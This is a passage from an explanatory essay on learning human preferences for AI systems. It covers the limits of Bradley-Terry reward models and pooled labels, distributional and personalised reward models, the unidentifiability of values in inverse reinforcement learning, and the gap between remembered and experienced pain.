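$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people pick $a$ over $b$. Each option is counted as winning half the time against itself. An option's Borda count is therefore its average win rate.

This follows from how the Bradley-Terry fit works. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. Since an option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the observed win rates have to come out in the same order. (If one option always wins, its score would grow without limit, so the theorem includes a penalty on large scores that leaves the order unchanged.)

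Borda count takes no direct account of how much people care. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer reply A, 40 people strongly prefer reply B, and everyone always picks the reply they value more:

| | Value to each of 60 people | Value to each of 40 people | Average value | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Reply B | 5 | 10 | 7 | 40% |

The fitted gap is about 0.41 in favour of A, so a system trained to maximise the score always gives A. Compared with B, 60 people gain one point each and 40 people lose ten points each. The developer can't tell this from the labels, which would be the same whether the 40 people valued B at 0.1 or at 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

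In one example of the danger of pooling labels, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer replies that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot slightly more convenient for them, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

Averaging the values in the table assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and nothing in the labels supports that. If the 60 people's values were seven times larger, at 42 for A and 35 for B, they would make the same choices, but A's average would be 25.2, just above B's 25. Anyone who claims that B is better on average therefore has to justify the common scale. Averaging also gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

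Inconsistent answers can reveal how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose the 100 people keep the same values but choose with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. The 60 then pick A only 73% of the time, because they barely prefer it, while the 40 almost never pick it. A's share falls to 44% and B wins. Perfectly consistent labels would have been less informative here, because someone who always picks A but barely prefers it looks the same as someone who cares deeply about it.

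Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count and the average rank options the same way if two conditions hold. People's departures from the average must have the same, reasonably smooth distribution for every option, and a departure on one option must not predict the departure on another. Random rating errors may meet these conditions, but the differences between people in the table don't, because those who dislike A are the ones who love B.

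With more than two options, the winner can depend on which other options the developer includes. If the developer adds a reply C that the 60 people like least and the 40 people place between B and A, A still beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 100 to 0. The average win rates against the other two replies are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that elections have separate candidates, while chatbot replies form a vast, structured space and the model changes as developers collect data. The replies that compete with A and B therefore depend partly on chance in training.

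The 60 people can put A back in first place by lying. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A leads with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport like this. A retest wouldn't detect the lie, because someone with a strategy can give the same false answer in every session.

The arithmetic is the same for one person over ten sessions. Suppose Ruth values the blunt reply at 6 and the consoling one at 5 in six sessions. In the other four, after bad news of her own, she values them at 0 and 10. She chooses the blunt reply most often, but its average value to her is 3.6, compared with 7 for the consoling one. The theorem covers this case because the day of the session is also hidden context. Treating a person's most frequent answer as their real one, as Gordon and colleagues do with the primary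 label, therefore amounts to a majority vote across that person's sessions. Comparing values across Ruth's days is probably easier than comparing them across people, since she can remember both moods, but her choices alone don't show how the values compare.

### Consistent people and inconsistent majorities

Perfect consistency in every person would not guarantee a consistent group. Suppose the developer adds a practical reply that only lists the dates for resitting the exam, and three annotators give these rankings in every session:

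| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Consoling | Practical |
| Ben | Consoling | Practical | Blunt |
| Chloe | Practical | Blunt | Consoling |

Two of the three annotators prefer the blunt reply to the consoling one, two prefer the consoling reply to the practical one, and two prefer the practical reply to the blunt one. Each annotator's test-retest agreement is 100%, but whichever reply the developer chooses, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

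If the pooled labels favor reply A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one, a Bradley-Terry model can't represent the cycle. It gives each reply a single score, and no three scores can satisfy all three preferences. Each reply wins half its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

Such cycles may be uncommon in practice. If three people ranked three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. But the chance increases with the number of replies, and a chatbot can produce a great many.

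### Reward models that keep the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each answer. A vote of two to one becomes 0.67 instead of 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can fit these labels only by moving the two answers' scores closer together, which still doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who firmly disagree.

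Soft labels also had mixed results in their tests of accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that designates one reply in each pair as better. Compared with majority labels, soft labels raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.4% for a model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.7% for one trained on MultiPref.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of possible values for each reply, for example as a mean and a variance. They tested it on comparisons that annotators had made by either helpfulness or harmlessness, and estimated how much of the variation in value depended on the replies and not on hidden context, such as the criterion used. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the two sets were pooled. The method thus detected the mixture without any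 record of which criterion each annotator had used.

A developer can use the range of scores to make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. When one distributional model scored each reply by the bottom end of its range, the rate was 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% instead of 68.2%. Without this caution, the same distributional model scored the harmful reply higher on 32.1% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model.

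Distributional models don't require individuals to be stable, but they can't show whether individuals are stable. These models also draw the values of the two replies independently, as if one person had judged A and somebody else had judged B. In the 60/40 example, a model with the correct range for each reply would predict that A wins only when it draws 6 for A and 5 for B, which happens 36% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. A range that fits people's choices may therefore be wrong about what they value.

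Fang and colleagues add that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these ranges, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this with two coarse labels per reply, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on MultiPref rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the version that scored 80.4% on RewardBench scored 58.2% on another benchmark, just below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. Other AI models supplied the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from those models' judgement, and one AI-generated score per reply contains no direct information about how much people differ.

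Other methods keep track of who disagrees. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's labels and write a short description of that person's values. Another model used the description to predict the person's remaining labels. On four large datasets, these value profiles preserved over 70% of the useful information in the original labels, measured by how much they improved predictions. They were usually more informative than demographic details, except in a political opinion survey where political affiliation was very informative.

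Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups, each with a shared profile. Using two groups preserved 60% of the useful information in a set of toxicity ratings and 51% in the political survey, but grouping helped much less with hate speech and moral judgements.

Value profiles depend heavily on each person labeling consistently. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an individual has a single correct answer only to the degree that people are self-consistent. If Ruth labels half her items in each mood, her profile could describe a compromise that fits neither mood. A profile may also describe how someone reads the word "toxic", even if the model describes that reading as one of their values.

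Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on posts where people broadly agreed, and its predictions correlated with individuals' ratings at 0.294. Adjusting the predictions to each person using 25 calibration questions raised this to 0.334. That is 66% higher than the correlation of 0.201 between two people, but most of the improvement came from the shared model before personalisation. Participants answered the calibration questions in the same hour-long study as the ratings, so some of the gain from personalisation may reflect a passing mood.

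Muhumuza and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from preserving disagreement. They trained one model on HateXplain's majority labels, another on soft labels, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three models were right on 80–83% of posts on which annotators agreed, but 55–58% of the others. The annotator-level model was the least accurate of the three on disputed posts, although it was less overconfident. Its average confidence when wrong about posts that split annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive" was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the majority-label model.

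This test doesn't fairly measure whether the annotator-level model learned what individuals think. The researchers averaged its outputs into one answer, which discards much of that information, and accuracy assumes that each post has one right label. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive, the majority label from a panel of three would be "hateful" only 65% of the time, so even a perfect model of the population would often fail to match the panel's label. A better test would check whether each output predicts the later labels of the annotator it represents.

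### When a single label is appropriate

Some questions have a correct answer. If a chatbot tells a student that the exam is in August and the university holds it in September, the reply is wrong however many annotators approve of it. When annotators disagree on such a question, some of them are mistaken, so there is no reason to preserve the disagreement. Pooling works well here as long as people are usually right and make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time.

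Taking a majority vote lowers accuracy when a shared mistake makes each person wrong more often than right. If an outdated web page misleads people so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel is right even less often. The developer should check the university's calendar instead of asking more annotators.

Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve legitimate disagreement, but they separate it from misread instructions and misclicks, which clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce. They also accept that some situations need a single decision even when people reasonably disagree. A court, for example, has to issue one ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions with it. A developer who has to choose one reply can likewise keep a record of the votes.

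Judgements of chatbot replies often mix factual questions with questions of value, so it makes sense to label them separately. One label can record whether the exam date is correct and another whether the tone suits the student. Even when people disagree about the tone, parts of that question may still have a correct answer. The psychiatrists, for example, may have disagreed partly because nobody had measured which replies lead people to seek help.

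## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from consistent behaviour

IRL, which infers a reward function from behaviour, should work best when the developer learns from one person who never wavers, because this avoids the problems of pooling and leaves no noise to average out. Even if the developer sees all of that person's behaviour, it fits many reward functions, including opposite ones. To choose between them, the developer has to assume something about how the person turns values into actions.

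### Ambiguity that more situations can remove

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described every reward function under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a condition that must hold for every action $a$:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \geq 0$$

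$R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the person behaves as observed, and $P_a$ gives them when the person takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state. The condition therefore means that departing from the observed behaviour for one step never increases the total discounted reward the person can expect.

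A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour, as with Bradley-Terry scores, and here multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability. No experiment can remove them, but rescaling is harmless, like counting rewards in cents instead of dollars.

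They use the term experimental unidentifiability for ambiguity that comes from seeing too few situations. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps the agent also likes another square, y, that lies on one of the shortest paths. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may have to choose between x and y. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

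That choice also shows roughly how much the agent likes y. Going to y brings the reward seven steps sooner, so if the discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much as x. If the discount factor is 0.9, the minimum is 48%.

An experimenter who can choose the environments freely can recover the whole reward function to any desired precision, apart from its scale and starting point. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states from the agent's direct choices. For each remaining state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. They adjust the odds after each answer, halving the range of possible values, so seven answers locate a state's value to within 1% of the distance between worst and best. When they instead simulated agents in a single maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong about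 some state's reward by more than 5 points on a scale where the highest reward was 10.

### Any value fits some planner

These guarantees depend on the agent acting optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can recover without that assumption. They treat a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the planner that turns it into behaviour. The result is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every situation:

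$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner observes only the person's policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the observed policy.

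Suppose Nadia eats a slice of cake every evening. At least three pairs explain this:

| What Nadia values | How she plans | What a helpful assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | She takes the best option open to her | Bring cake |
| She dislikes cake | She takes the worst option open to her | Keep cake away |
| She is indifferent to cake | She follows a habit | Nothing in particular |

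Each explanation predicts with certainty that Nadia will eat cake tonight, so a learner that starts with probabilities of 90%, 1% and 9% will still have those probabilities after a hundred evenings of cake. If she tossed a coin each evening, the chance of a hundred cakes in a row would be less than one in a million trillion trillion. Her consistency is therefore strong evidence that she isn't choosing at random, but it is no evidence about whether she likes cake.

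More varied situations don't help either, unlike in the maze. Suppose Nadia buys cake whenever it costs less than $10 and never when it costs more. If she likes cake and plans well, a slice is worth $10 to her. In the perverse explanation, she dislikes cake as much as most people dislike losing $10, likes parting with money, and always chooses the option she values less. At $6, buying leaves her $4 worse off by her own standards, so she buys. At $15, it would leave her $5 better off, so she refuses. The habit explanation also still fits if the habit is "buy cake if it costs less than $10". A test can rule out a particular habit, such as eating whatever is already on the table, but a longer habit will fit the new result.

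If an assistant can't rule out any reward function, it can't be sure of avoiding large mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever such an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss possible. In Nadia's case, no plan does better in the worst case than bringing cake on alternate evenings, which would be wrong on half the evenings whether she loves cake or hates it.

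Most people would dismiss the perverse planner as far-fetched and prefer a simpler explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help, if it means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward function. Their argument has these steps:

1. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by running one on the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
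2. Take whichever explanation of Nadia seems right and run it to get her policy. Then add a line stating that she follows this policy and wants nothing. The new explanation is barely longer than the old one.
3. A similar trick gives her one point for whatever the policy does next and zero for anything else, with a planner that grabs the most points available at once. Reversing both the points and the planner gives another short explanation.
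4. Reversing the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation also takes very little extra code. It leaves her behaviour unchanged and turns everything she likes into something she dislikes.

A simplicity prior usually halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so even ten extra bits would favour the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. But which explanation is longer depends on the programming language, and in most languages "take the lowest" is no longer than "take the highest". A learner that relied on such differences would be basing its conclusions about Nadia on the design of a programming language.

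Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and sometimes change after an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the main result doesn't need it. Even if the sensible explanation only ties with its opposite, the assistant can't use simplicity to decide whether to bring cake.

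Opposite values can also produce the same behaviour in people who plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Watching her play when she can see Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she isn't acting against her own goals. Seeing how she reached the decision would also help, provided we knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

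### What inconsistency adds

As with pooled labels, wavering can reveal how strongly a person prefers an option. The Bradley-Terry formula, rearranged, gives the gap between two scores from how often the person picks each option:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Someone who picks A 80% of the time has a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a gap of ln 99, or 4.60. At 100% the formula has no finite answer, so perfect consistency shows the order of the options but not the size of the gap.

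With a finite number of choices, the learner can set a minimum for the gap. If someone picks A ten times out of ten, the gap is probably at least 1.1 (using a 95% confidence bound), and if they pick it a hundred times out of a hundred, it is probably at least 3.5. Further choices of A raise the minimum but never provide a maximum.

The size of the gap between two options matters when an assistant has to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose a person picks cake over fruit 80% of the time and fruit over nothing 99% of the time. If nothing scores 0, fruit scores 4.60 and cake 5.98. The assistant can either bring fruit for certain or try a bakery that has cake half the time and nothing otherwise. The bakery scores 2.99 on average, so the assistant should bring fruit. If the person had always picked cake over fruit and fruit over nothing, the assistant would know the order but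 not the size of the gaps, so it couldn't make this decision.

Amin and Singh's gambles are another way to measure how much more a person values one option than another, and they work even if the person's choices never vary. If a perfectly consistent person is only just willing to swap a guaranteed piece of fruit for a 77% chance of cake, the fruit is worth 77% as much to them as the cake. This method assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, while the noisy-choice method assumes that their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer could use both and check whether the results agree.

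A learner that estimates the gap between two options from how often a person wavers measures it in units of that person's noise. If tiredness makes someone half as reliable, a measured gap of 1.39 shrinks to 0.69, and they pick their favourite 67% of the time instead of 80%. From the choices alone, the learner can't tell whether the person was tired or cared less. It also can't tell which option the person prefers, because in the more general version of the formula, choices depend only on the gap multiplied by the reliability β. A person with a gap of 1.39 and a β of 1 behaves exactly like one with a gap of −1.39 and a β of −1, so the perverse explanation of Nadia's choices would still fit even if she sometimes skipped the cake.

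Biases, like random errors, can carry information. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this with simulated people, whose true reward functions they knew. They started with the calculation a rational agent would make and changed one part at a time. For example, some simulated people discounted the future too heavily, while others overestimated their control over random events or the chance of a good outcome.

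In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, the learner knew exactly which bias each person had and how strong it was. After 30 observed actions, it identified the reward function better from a person with a bias at its most favourable strength than from a fully rational person. This held for every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many other settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that biases usually help.

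The paper's driving example shows how mistakes can reveal preferences. A rational driver merges into traffic in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, so the learner can't infer this preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver stays in lane if she doesn't care about speed but starts to overtake on the right if she does. Because her mistake depends on what she wants, a learner that models her as short-sighted can infer her preference from it.

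*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) uses statistical analysis to study people who choose between two options with incomplete information. It finds that their preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, even if they don't decide optimally. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient or send them home. If every diagnosis were certain, she would treat the sick and send home the healthy, however she weighed the harm of each mistake. If diagnoses are uncertain and she treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of being ill, she apparently regards a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

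### When the learner has the wrong model of the person

These benefits depend on the learner having the right model. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, treating systematically biased people as merely noisy could produce worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour. This is because a learner with the wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward function, whereas one that ignores behaviour remains uncertain. A learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength slightly wrong still did better than one that assumed random noise.

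Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a small error in the learner's model of the person guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where the person's actions lead, no guarantee can place the inferred reward closer than 0.5 to the true one, and functions that far apart are nearly unrelated.

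Large rewards at different times can almost cancel, so a small change in the weight a person gives the future can change their choice. Suppose Nadia's cake gives her 900 points of pleasure tonight and 1,000 points of stomach ache tomorrow. If she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.89, the ache counts for 890 and she eats the cake, but if she gives it a weight of 0.91, the ache counts for 910 and she doesn't.

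Suppose her true discount factor is 0.89 but the learner assumes 0.91. When she eats the cake, the learner infers that the pleasure outweighs the ache at 0.91, but at that factor the cake loses her 10 points. If the pleasure and the ache were both a hundred times larger, the loss would be 1,000 points, which might outweigh everything else in her evening, even though the gap between the discount factors would be the same.

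Misjudging how noisy a person is does much less harm. If the learner assumes that Nadia is twice as reliable as she is, it halves all the gaps between her scores but keeps the options in the right order. This is reassuring for developers who use the Bradley-Terry model, provided that people depart from their values only through random noise.

Skalse and Abate's worst-case results show that some reward functions would lead the learner to badly wrong conclusions, but not that people's actual reward functions are like this. The simulations in *Human irrationality* averaged over many cases, which is probably why slightly wrong models did better there. Skalse and Abate add that a developer might avoid the worst cases by restricting which reward functions the learner considers. To do this safely, the developer has to know that the true reward function is still included.

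A system that influences people can make their preferences even harder to infer from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative adverts: when these lead people to buy a product, a naive learner infers that they really like it. If Nadia's phone suggested cake every evening, she might eat it just as consistently, and the learner would attribute this to her tastes even though the phone's suggestions were partly the cause.

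### Choices that shift with time

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. A person who discounts this way never changes their plans simply because time has passed. But behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a steep drop in the near future and a gentler one later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym.

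Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 from the benefits afterwards. A reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+t)$. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward function, and each may behave the same way every time. Someone who buys a membership every January and stops going every February has perfect test-retest agreement, but a learner that models her as rational would have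 to assign reward to paying for the gym itself.

Knowing the right model isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data, a learner that knows exactly how someone discounts generally can't work out what that person's reward function would recommend under a different form of discounting. The gym example shows why. Compare two naive people who choose with some random noise:

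| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Paul | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Ines values being fit and dreads the effort of exercise. Paul likes having a membership card and gets nothing from exercise. To both of them, buying a gym membership looks 1 point better than going home, and once they are at the gym, exercising looks 1 point worse than not exercising. With a β of 1, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises 27% of the time, so no amount of data on these choices would distinguish them.

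An assistant that weighs the present and the future equally should help Ines exercise, since she gains 14 points overall, but should leave Paul alone, since he loses 1. People often want this kind of help because they hope an assistant will give the future more weight than they do. The learner can imitate Ines perfectly without learning whether exercise would benefit her.

The experimenter could separate these two by offering the benefits without the exercise, if that were possible. Someone would still have to decide which point of view should count. Ines prefers exercise when she buys the membership and prefers to go home when she arrives at the gym, and the data can't show which preference is the mistake.

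### What the proposed solutions assume

One response to these problems is to build known biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, used Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting at the same time as the person's preferences. Such a learner could infer that someone who buys gym memberships and doesn't use them may be a naive planner.

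This approach relies on the assumption that the list of possible biases is right and that everything on it is a bias. The developer can test part of this by checking whether a model with hyperbolic discounting predicts new choices better than one without it. But better predictions don't show that preferring tonight's comfort to next month's fitness is an error, because someone who thinks life is short may hold that preference as a value.

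The learner could also estimate the biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. The developer can separate the steps by first learning the planner from tasks with a known goal, such as a game that pays money for points, and then applying it elsewhere. This assumes people plan the same way in both settings. The developer can check that assumption in a second game with known goals, but not for decisions about health or friendship, where the learner is still trying to find the goal.

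Another approach is to combine behaviour with other kinds of feedback, as Skalse and Abate briefly suggest. Ines and Paul behave identically at the gym, but if someone asked them to compare being fit with being unfit, Ines would presumably choose fitness and Paul wouldn't care. Their answers would help because the question is about the benefits alone, without the effort that comes first.

This works only if the learner has a correct account of how at least one kind of feedback relates to the person's values. If answers and behaviour conflict, the developer knows that some part of the model is wrong, but not which part. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same influence may affect both. Ines may say that she values fitness because people expect her to, and buy the membership for the same reason. The theorem about planners also applies to answers, since speaking is a form of behaviour.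 Someone who calls cake delicious could like it, or could hate it and systematically say the opposite of what they feel.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes using the relations between a person's values. People care about many things that they never have a chance to show in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he wouldn't want one there. In the paper's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. The value of an outcome $o$ is whatever it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

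$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

If Miriam thinks a vaccine will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and having flu is 100 points worse for her than not having it, the vaccine is worth 6 points to her even if she gets nothing else from it. A learner that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated couldn't predict that she would also wash her hands to avoid flu.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value a thing in proportion to how much they expect it to help them reach their goals, and that the learner knows what they believe. A developer can partly test both assumptions. If Miriam loses interest in this year's vaccine after hearing that it doesn't work, she probably wanted it for protection. If she still wants it, she may have another reason or may be acting out of habit.

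But we can't tell from the relations whether Miriam likes or dislikes the things they connect. If we reverse everything she values for its own sake, the formula reverses the value of the vaccine too, and a perverse planner would still have her vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx also acknowledges that knowing someone's values doesn't always tell us what to do about them. If a person wants to smoke because they wrongly believe it is harmless, the assistant has to choose between what they want and what they would want if they knew the facts.

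Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that developers add normative assumptions openly. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since observation alone can't justify these judgements, people must share some prior assumptions about what others value and what counts as roughly rational. For instance, if a developer assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, and Nadia says every morning that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, the learner can conclude that eating it the night before probably went against her values.

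The essay *Normative assumptions* argues that calling something a bias depends on what we think shouldn't matter. It compares three situations in which people might offer different prices for the same product:

- They have just heard a high or a low random number.
- The seller has complimented or insulted them.
- The seller has complimented or insulted them, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

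The essay treats the effect of the random number as a bias, the response to public treatment as perfectly rational, and the response to a private compliment or insult as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in each situation, so the different classifications come from our view that dignity and reputation are relevant to what people value and random numbers are not.

Showing that a habit costs money doesn't prove that it is irrational either. Economists often argue that a pattern of choices is irrational by describing a series of trades in which the person keeps paying and ends up where they started. A comment on the essay replies that the person might enjoy making those choices, in which case they are paying for entertainment. We usually reject this explanation because of our views about what people enjoy.

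Developers can check whether Nadia accepts a normative assumption, whether other people would judge her the same way, and whether rewording the assumption changes its results. *Normative assumptions* warns that asking more questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because a database of lies and half-truths still depends on somebody's judgement of which statements are lies. If Nadia says at breakfast that the cake was a mistake and says at dinner that breakfast is no time to think about cake, the developer has to decide which statement to believe, and observing her eat cake on many more evenings won't help.

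## Feelings and brain signals as labels

If Nadia says at breakfast that she regrets eating cake and defends it at dinner, a developer might want to ignore both statements and measure how she feels with a headset that records brain activity. She wouldn't have to remember anything, and she would have less chance to give a polite answer. But Nadia can be in several states about the same piece of cake, and the developer first has to train the headset's software on somebody's labels of which brain activity goes with which state.

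### One event, several states

Nadia may crave the cake all afternoon and then find it only pleasant. She has a feeling at each bite, a memory of the cake the next day, and an opinion about whether she should eat cake at all. A developer could use any of these as the label, and they often conflict.

Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which adds up how someone feels from moment to moment, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad they judge the episode to have been afterwards. If $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$ and the episode lasts until $T$, experienced utility is:

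$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues compared the pain people felt during an experience with their later choice about repeating it. Thirty-two students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in the water for 90 seconds. The first 60 seconds were the same as in the shorter trial. Over the last 30, the researchers warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt but usually a little less. Asked to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer one.

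Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 7. The short trial adds up to 480 points of pain (8 × 60) and the long one to 705, so the students chose the trial with more total pain. Their choice makes sense if they mostly remembered the worst moment and the last one, which average 8 for the short trial and 7.5 for the long one.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in hospital patients in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996). During colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, 154 patients rated their pain every minute. Their overall ratings afterwards correlated at 0.67 with the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, but at only 0.03 with the procedure's length. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003). For half of them, the doctor left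 the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant than the other half did (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10), and their odds of coming back for another colonoscopy were about 1.4 times as high.

A system that minimised remembered pain would add the extra minutes, while one that minimised pain as patients felt it would leave them out. There is a case for minimising remembered pain, because patients keep the memory for years and those who come back for screening may have a cancer caught early. But patients still have to go through the extra minutes. Choosing between the two targets takes a normative assumption, even if both kinds of pain are measured perfectly.

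Wanting and liking can also occur separately. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson describe evidence that rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food but still make the facial expressions that go with pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In people, clicks and viewing time probably reflect wanting more than liking. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that videos can be highly engaging when they make viewers envious or angry, so a recommender that learns from engagement may keep users watching and make them unhappy.

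A person's considered judgement can oppose all of these states. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives another example, a test in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand that this will get them only two. A learner that took the outcome of each choice as the child's preference would conclude that the child prefers fewer treats.

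### Affect as the carrier of value

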